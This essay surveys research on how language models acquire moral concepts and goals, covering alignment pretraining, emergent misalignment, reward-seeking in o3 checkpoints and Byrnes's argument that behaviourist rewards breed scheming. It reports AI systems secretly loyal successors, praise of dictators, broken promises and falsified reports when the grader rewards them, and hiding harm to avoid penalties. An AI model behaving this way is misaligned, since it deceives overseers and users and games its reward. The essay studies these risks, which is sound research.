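### Agreement without the same reasons

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) looked for human moral categories inside 23 newer models with downloadable weights. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, sorted into five pairs of opposites such as care and harm. They averaged each model's internal activity over the clearest examples of each category, then checked whether the averages for opposites pointed in different directions.

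The averages for care and harm overlapped in 18 of the 23 models, while those for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in all 23. Within a category, actions that people considered typical were only modestly closer to the average. The correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

This is weaker evidence of a missing concept than it may seem. Care and harm often involve the same subjects, such as illness, children and injury, so their averages could overlap even if the model can tell the two apart. Li and colleagues also trained probes to recover the human judgements from the models' activity, with limited success. But each judgement came from one person, whose quirks no probe could predict.

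In a more informative experiment, they trained four models on the same judgements in two ways. Training on the preferred answers quickly made the models' moral verdicts more accurate, but it left the arrangement of their internal categories almost unchanged and made them worse at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Training the arrangement directly improved the verdicts only a little, but made the models better at recognising these requests. Scrambled judgements produced a smaller improvement, so human moral categories may not account for the whole benefit.

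Models can also reach the same verdicts as people while giving different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators 88–89% of the time. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

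People most often judged excuses irrelevant (38%), while the three leading models judged them "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned promises much less than people did. They surely have the concept of a promise, so they seem to give promises less weight than people do.

But people also disagreed with each other about reasons. When judging everyday wrongs, two people's chosen principles overlapped by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for a person and a model. Only five people annotated, all from similar Central European backgrounds. The reasons a model gives may differ from what determined its verdict.

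### The pointers problem

A learner that reproduces people's ratings perfectly may still miss what they value. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world. Most of these things are *latent variables*, which people infer because they can't observe them directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smile, but can judge the friend's happiness only from signs such as smiles.

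A rating therefore reflects an estimate:

rating = expected value, given what the rater has seen

Suppose someone deliberately harms a colleague and makes it look like an accident. By the scoring rule above, the act is worth −7, but fooled raters will give it −3. A learner that takes ratings at face value will learn that hiding malice makes an act 4 points better.

Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. The person gives lower ratings to worlds where they see mass graves, but they mostly see the graves in worlds where journalists have reported the killings. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news.

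The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people can't foresee all the consequences, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as someone from the Middle Ages would struggle to judge genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so the AI can't learn from those choices how much they care.

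Some of the things people value may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts their picture of the world will make bad predictions, but a more accurate picture may contain nothing that the value applies to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because a person's concepts seem to point to things in the world, and the AI has to find out what, if anything, they point to.

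Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on when one learner's concept translates into another's addresses part of this problem, and its guarantee still holds if its conditions are slightly violated. They also point out that people manage to understand each other at all, which suggests that human concepts largely converge.

A model trained on text may have an advantage over the AI in Wentworth's example, because people write about their beliefs about the world as well as the world. It can learn what believers think would please a ghost and also that ghosts don't exist. But this knowledge doesn't help if the raters never discover hidden harms, because a model then earns the same ratings for pursuing "nobody noticed any harm" as for pursuing "nobody was harmed".

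### Missing, unused or wrongly weighted

Large language models have far more features than the learner in the worked example, so they are unlikely to lack a concept of malice entirely. The greater danger may be that a model gives a feature the wrong weight or doesn't use it. For example, models that could rate the emotional side of abstract words rarely mentioned feelings unprompted.

These faults should be easier to correct, and Wu and Shi partly corrected one by adjusting Gemma's weak internal signal of malice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives a theoretical reason for optimism, finding that a robot with unnecessary features still eventually learns to perform as well as possible. Having too many features is therefore far better than having too few.

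That reassurance depends on the features varying separately in the data. Suppose a learner has features for harm, malice and angry words, and its examples include accidental harm, but malice and angry words always appear together. It can learn that harm is worth −3 and that the other two features total −4, but not how to divide the −4 between them. If it splits the penalty equally, it will give −2 to a calm poisoner whose attempt fails, where people would give −4, and −2 to someone who swears after stubbing a toe, where people would give 0.

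One example of a person swearing harmlessly, with a score of 0, would show that swearing alone doesn't raise the score. But the more features a model has, the more of them will happen to occur together in its data, and someone has to find the cases that separate them. Merker and colleagues' robots could search for useful questions because they started with a short list of candidate features, but nobody has a complete list for a large language model.

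A model could still lack some features, most plausibly those that people know from experience and rarely describe. How much a particular injury hurts may be one. If so, reweighting the model's existing features would at best approximate it, and the approximation could fail for injuries unlike those in its training text. If a model failed the test of painful injuries proposed earlier, and kept failing after training on many human comparisons of such injuries, it would probably need a new feature, not just different weights.

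## Whether text or experience sets a model's goals

A model could have every feature it needs to recognise harm and still cause harm, depending on its goals. Those goals could come from the text it learns to predict or from the rewards it later gets for acting. Researchers can change the text or the rewards while keeping the other fixed, which nobody can do with a child.

### Changing what a model reads

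In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried to build people's preferences into pretraining. Their models were tiny by today's standards, with about 124 million *parameters*, or weights. In the method that worked best, an automatic scorer marked each stretch of training text as good or bad, for instance by how abusive it was, and the model learned to predict both kinds of text along with the marks. When asked for text marked good, the model produced up to ten times less unwanted material than one trained in the usual way. Adding the marks only late in training worked less well. These models learned to write politely on request, which falls short of having a goal.

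Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs doing so. Training text includes stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a large technical literature on how an AI might deceive its makers. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only what the text contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text, but with the roughly 9% that discussed AI filtered out and replaced. The other two got ordinary text with about 1% machine-written news reports, papers and film plots added, each showing an AI facing a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in the text added for one model and well in the text added for the other.

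Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so the models' answers to those show whether the effect carried over to other situations.

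| Training text | Bad option chosen, situations covered | Bad option chosen, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, whereas the filtered text contained almost nothing about such choices.

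All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of the earlier text survived. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps bad conduct is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

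The scores of 45% and 51% for bad conduct may mean only that a small model hardly preferred either option, since picking at random would score 50%. The low scores are more informative because guessing would not produce a score of 6%. But choosing between two written options is closer to predicting what an AI assistant would do than to acting to bring about an outcome. The researchers also trained each model only once, and their post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use heavily.

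The experiment shows that stories about AI can change how a model expects an AI to behave. Because all four models were trained on much the same text about people, it doesn't show whether training on more text about human suffering would make a model more inclined to prevent it.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on a narrow kind of text can change its behavior well beyond that subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising dictators or proposing that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-4o had already gone through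 OpenAI's post-training, which did not prevent this change.

When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misconduct disappeared, even though the assistant's code was the same. This suggests that the misconduct had spread because the model responded to what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

This fits the *character account*, which Anthropic calls the persona selection model. It holds that a base model learns from text how characters of many kinds behave, and that post-training mostly selects one of them to be the assistant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes this selection as constraining some traits strongly, such as helpfulness, and others less, such as honesty. The account extends the argument from imitation, in which a model's conduct depends on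 the weight it gives each character.

Suppose a model gives a decent programmer a weight of 99% and a saboteur 1%. The decent programmer leaves a hidden security hole in 1% of answers, by mistake, and the saboteur leaves one in half of them. If training changes the weights as a careful reader would, each example of a hidden hole multiplies the odds in the saboteur's favour by 50:

- after one example, the saboteur has a weight of 34%
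- after two examples, 96%

If the user asked for security holes in the code, a helpful assistant and a saboteur would both supply them, so the examples wouldn't be evidence for either character. The saboteur would also give bad advice on other subjects, which is why training on code could affect a model's answers about dictators.

The same arithmetic might explain why Tice and colleagues found that training on text about well-behaved AI didn't protect their models from this kind of spread. If the saboteur started with a weight of 0.01%, a hundred times lower, it would still pass 90% after three examples. A lower starting weight therefore makes little difference after thousands of examples that all favor the saboteur. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, since GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally.

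Researchers at OpenAI reported more direct evidence in 2025. They found a component inside GPT-4o that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and adjusting it could produce or suppress the wider misconduct. Something like a character was therefore involved in the misconduct, although a component that responds to such speech need not represent a whole person with aims.

Milder lessons can spread too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values, one at a time, in eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, some base and some already post-trained. The values included empathy, honesty and creativity, with deception and violence for comparison. For each value, they took pairs of answers from existing collections in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer. The number of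 pairs ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

Training a model to express one value often led it to express others. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and models trained for honesty also expressed respect. Models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more harmful requests from a standard set of 500. Those trained for violence, deception or creativity refused fewer, and creativity reduced refusals the most. Training for any of the values made models more likely to validate the user, which can become flattery.

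This is unsurprising on the character account, because traits that go together in people also go together in text. But some of the pairs are nearly synonyms, and a program that labels an answer as just may also label it as fair. Arora and colleagues also measured these side effects while the models were instructed to express the target value, so the instruction could have caused some of them. Without the instruction, training hardly changed already post-trained models, raising the share of their answers on political topics that expressed the target value from about 3% to about 4%. In base models, the share rose from under 2% to between 5% and 11%. The researchers tested what models express in writing and didn't train them further afterwards, so the results don't show that any model acquired a lasting goal.

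### Rewriting the text as one learner's life

If post-training only selects among characters, developers might do better to give the model one good character from the start. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose rewriting the whole pretraining collection as the life of a single learner who speaks as "I". For *Moby Dick*, the model would get an account of the narrator sitting down to read it, rather than the bare text. A biography of a scientist who faked data would come with the narrator's thoughts on how one lie led to others. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land.

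The model would learn simple ideas before difficult ones, such as definitions of honesty before dilemmas in journalism, and would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative. Because it would learn everything from the viewpoint of the same "I", Aydin and colleagues expect its knowledge and values to become hard to separate. An existing language model would rewrite the training text. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick such a model into misbehaving, but argue that nobody would be trying to do so while it rewrote the text. The new model could then hold the same values as the existing one, but more firmly.

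The proposal reports no experiments of its own and cites work by Korbak and colleagues as an encouraging first step. Later results support parts of the proposal. Tice and colleagues showed that machine-written text about good conduct can change how a model behaves after post-training. But their documents described AI systems from the outside, in forms such as news reports, so such text can have some effect without a first-person narrator.

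Starting from the first token may not be necessary either. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the post-trained model chose the bad option 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples ran throughout. Korbak and colleagues had found a clear advantage in starting early, but they were studying unwanted text rather than an AI's choices. Feng, Goodman and Frank found that putting conversations with the youngest children first didn't help their models learn grammar. That result counts only a little against the proposal, because learning grammar is different from learning morality.

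Training on a first-person story may not amount to living through it. Take the sentence "I bit him, and he screamed and dropped the truck." Pretraining penalises a poor prediction of "screamed" just as it would if the sentence began with "She". The model being trained didn't want the truck or choose to bite. Another model wrote the boy's reaction, and the model being trained can't learn what would have happened if it had asked for the truck instead, unless the story includes that too.

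The rewritten collection therefore consists only of selected text written to resemble lived experience. It might repeat the usual omissions, as the machine-written captions in Kamath and colleagues' study did.

The idea may still have value if the character account is right, because a model trained on trillions of tokens narrated by one consistent, decent "I" may continue as that "I" when someone gives it a task. A fair test would train one model on documents rewritten so that the events happen to "I", train another on the same documents with the events happening to somebody called Mara, and give both the same post-training. If only the first-person model behaved better, the perspective would matter, whereas if both did, the improvement would come from the moral comments added in the rewriting.

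### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn instead from a continuous stream of their own actions and the results, over months or years. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world rather than people's opinions of untested answers. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by someone who had eaten the cake, instead of someone who had only read the recipe.

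Silver and Sutton want user feedback to adjust the reward, rather than tying it permanently to one measurement. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a second network would turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust that network. They suggest that people could use such feedback to correct a badly chosen reward before it did much damage.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build such agents. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call machine-written training data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent must keep learning after its release. They would agree with Gopnik that finding things out differs from receiving what others have found.

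Byrnes, who developed the theory of social instincts, replied in 2025 that the essay leaves the hardest problem unsolved, which is determining what should count as reward. Consequences only teach a learner which acts lead to reward. An agent rewarded for signs that its user is satisfied could produce those signs by helping the user, but also by deceiving or pressuring them. Correcting the reward later won't reliably fix this, because a capable agent could foresee the correction and try to prevent it.

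Suppose a household robot loses a point whenever someone reports that it hurt them. After a year, it has learned a great deal about people, all from experience. If it has learned that frightened children don't report being hurt, it can avoid losing points by frightening a child it has hurt, and more experience would make it better at this.

Byrnes calls rewards of this kind *behaviourist*, meaning they depend only on a system's visible actions and their results. He argues in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* that punishing such a system for misconduct can teach it not to get caught. A commenter on the post objected that current training counts only what happens within a fairly short time, so a long scheme wouldn't be rewarded, and that Byrnes had shown only that scheming might happen. The objection is reasonable for short tasks, but it becomes weaker as developers train agents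 on longer ones, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

### Whose side a model takes

Byrnes's worry is hard to test by watching a model, because a model that keeps promises and one that does whatever earns reward act alike as long as keeping promises earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believes about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that these beliefs guide its behavior.

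They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how AI systems respond, so the model can't simply imitate them. Then both copies face the same choice, and the measure is

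gap = rate of the act when the grader favours it − rate of the act when the grader opposes it

The leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, so the gap should be negative for a model that follows its developers and positive for one that seeks reward.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its programming task without it.

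| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. More reinforcement learning had made its honesty depend on the reward it expected. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

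Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other party was the leadership, users or an invented European law. The model's preferences among those other parties changed much less. However, the evidence for an increase in siding with the grader was mixed on two of the four main tests.

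To check the method, they trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a particular party. The method identified the right party each time on the simplest test, but on the three harder ones it worked less well for the copy trained to please users. A version of the same model that other researchers had taught to cheat on programming tests favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, up from 33 before that training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the study, adds an example without invented documents. A late version of o3 answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after noticing a stray note that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

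The main result comes from one model's training and may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on something specific to o3. The released o3 had also gone through safety training that the tested versions lacked.

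Even so, this is the best evidence here that learning from consequences can give a model a goal. The late version pursued the grader's approval across tasks, using opposite means depending on what it believed would work. Reading documents changed the model's beliefs about what the grader would approve, but those beliefs affected its behavior because of the earlier reinforcement learning.

### How text and reward combine

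Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which draws on 318 post-training runs, expresses this in a formula. In each round of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

share of attempts that show the behaviour × how much better than average those attempts score

A behaviour's starting share comes from the earlier stages, which train the model on text, and the second factor comes from the reward. If two behaviours score equally well, but one appears in 1% of attempts and the other in 0.01%, the more common one gains weight a hundred times as fast at first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the group behind the alignment pretraining work, calls this a rich-get-richer effect. In the Beam report, behaviour before reinforcement learning predicted behaviour afterwards, but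 some behaviours became far more or less common. Both factors together gave better predictions than the starting share alone.

This suggests that good text may protect a model better in reinforcement learning than it did against the examples of insecure code. Training on examples shows the model the bad behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce that behaviour only after the model produces it, so a behaviour that text has made very rare will seldom be rewarded.

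A trait can also spread without earning reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average level changes in proportion to how strongly it goes together with success. A trait that appears in none of the model's attempts therefore can't change. Suppose developers reward a customer-service model only for closing complaints, and 20 of every 100 replies are callous at first. Callous replies close 60% of complaints, because people give up, and kind replies close 40%, so 12 of the 44 successes, or 27%, are callous. If the model repeats its successes in the same proportions, more than 90% of its replies will be callous after ten rounds. In experiments on small language models, traits that went together with reward rose as the equation predicted, and traits that went together with failure fell.

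More varied training might help to avoid such accidents, because a bad habit that is rewarded in one task would fail in others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of these pressures. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training also favours strategies that work in every task, including working out what the grader rewards. Suppose developers run 100,000 attempts, split evenly between the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a habit that works in only one of them has 10,000 chances to be rewarded, and with 1,000 kinds it has 100. A general strategy has 100,000 chances either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a very rare tendency to seek reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

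But trying to do what the user really wants is also a general strategy. When the grader rewards exactly what people intend, this strategy scores as well as reward-seeking, so the second factor in the Beam formula favours neither, and whichever was more common at the start keeps its advantage. Reward-seeking scores higher when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. If this reasoning is right, the more accurate the grader is, the more a model's goals depend on text rather than reward.

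Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly distinguishes training a model's actions from training its motivations. Two motives can produce the same act, and a high score reinforces whichever one produced it. Developers who look only at the act can't tell which motive they have strengthened.

The mechanism can also spread good conduct. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. The models then improved on many other tests of good behaviour and resisted better when people pressured them to misbehave. These tests don't distinguish a truthful model from one that has learned that graders like truth, but Højmark and colleagues' method could.

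Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by putting the four models from the pretraining study through the same reinforcement learning, with a grader that sometimes rewards cheating. They could then give each model conflicting beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model that had read good examples still followed its developers' intentions while the others followed the grader, text would have set a goal that survived reinforcement learning. If all four switched to following the grader at about the same rate, reward would have overridden the effect of the text. The models would probably need more than 6.9 billion parameters to handle tasks where cheating is useful.

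### What a child's experience contains

Children also learn not to get caught. The girl who bit the boy for his truck may well check where her father is before she bites again. If she learned only from scolding, she would behave well when she expected someone to notice, much like the late version of o3. But most children come to dislike hurting others even when nobody is watching.

On Byrnes's theory, a girl who bites a boy she likes feels bad about his pain whether or not her father sees the bite, so hiding it doesn't remove the penalty. A model's usual training has no equivalent, because the grader scores only answers and results. Developers could try to imitate it by reading the model's internal activity and, for example, rewarding the model less when it makes a plan while representing another person's distress. But this could backfire, because the model could avoid the lower reward by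 no longer representing the distress.

A child also has to keep living with the people she hurts. A boy she bites may refuse to play with her the next day, and so may his friends. A simulated task usually ends when the grader scores it, and the next one involves different people. Children also get bitten themselves. A model can read about being bitten, but nothing that happens to it in a programming task hurts it in a way it could recognise in someone else.

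Another difference is how much of the learning comes from other people's reactions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses agents that learn from people when to finish a task and when to put something else first. In its model, if people reward finishing in 30% of situations that look alike to the agent, the most successful agents finish 30% of the time, and if people never reward it, they never finish. By contrast, an agent with a built-in bonus for finishing will nearly always finish once the task is valuable enough, even where no person has ever approved.

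Later training can undo what such an agent has learned from people. Each practice task that rewards only finishing moves it back towards finishing, and an agent with ten times as much experience of people's reactions takes about ten times as many of these tasks to reverse. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about real models, but developers do control how much of each kind of training a model gets, and when. A child gets people's reactions every day while she learns everything else, whereas a model may get most of its lessons about people early on and then practise on a very large number of tasks where only the score counts.
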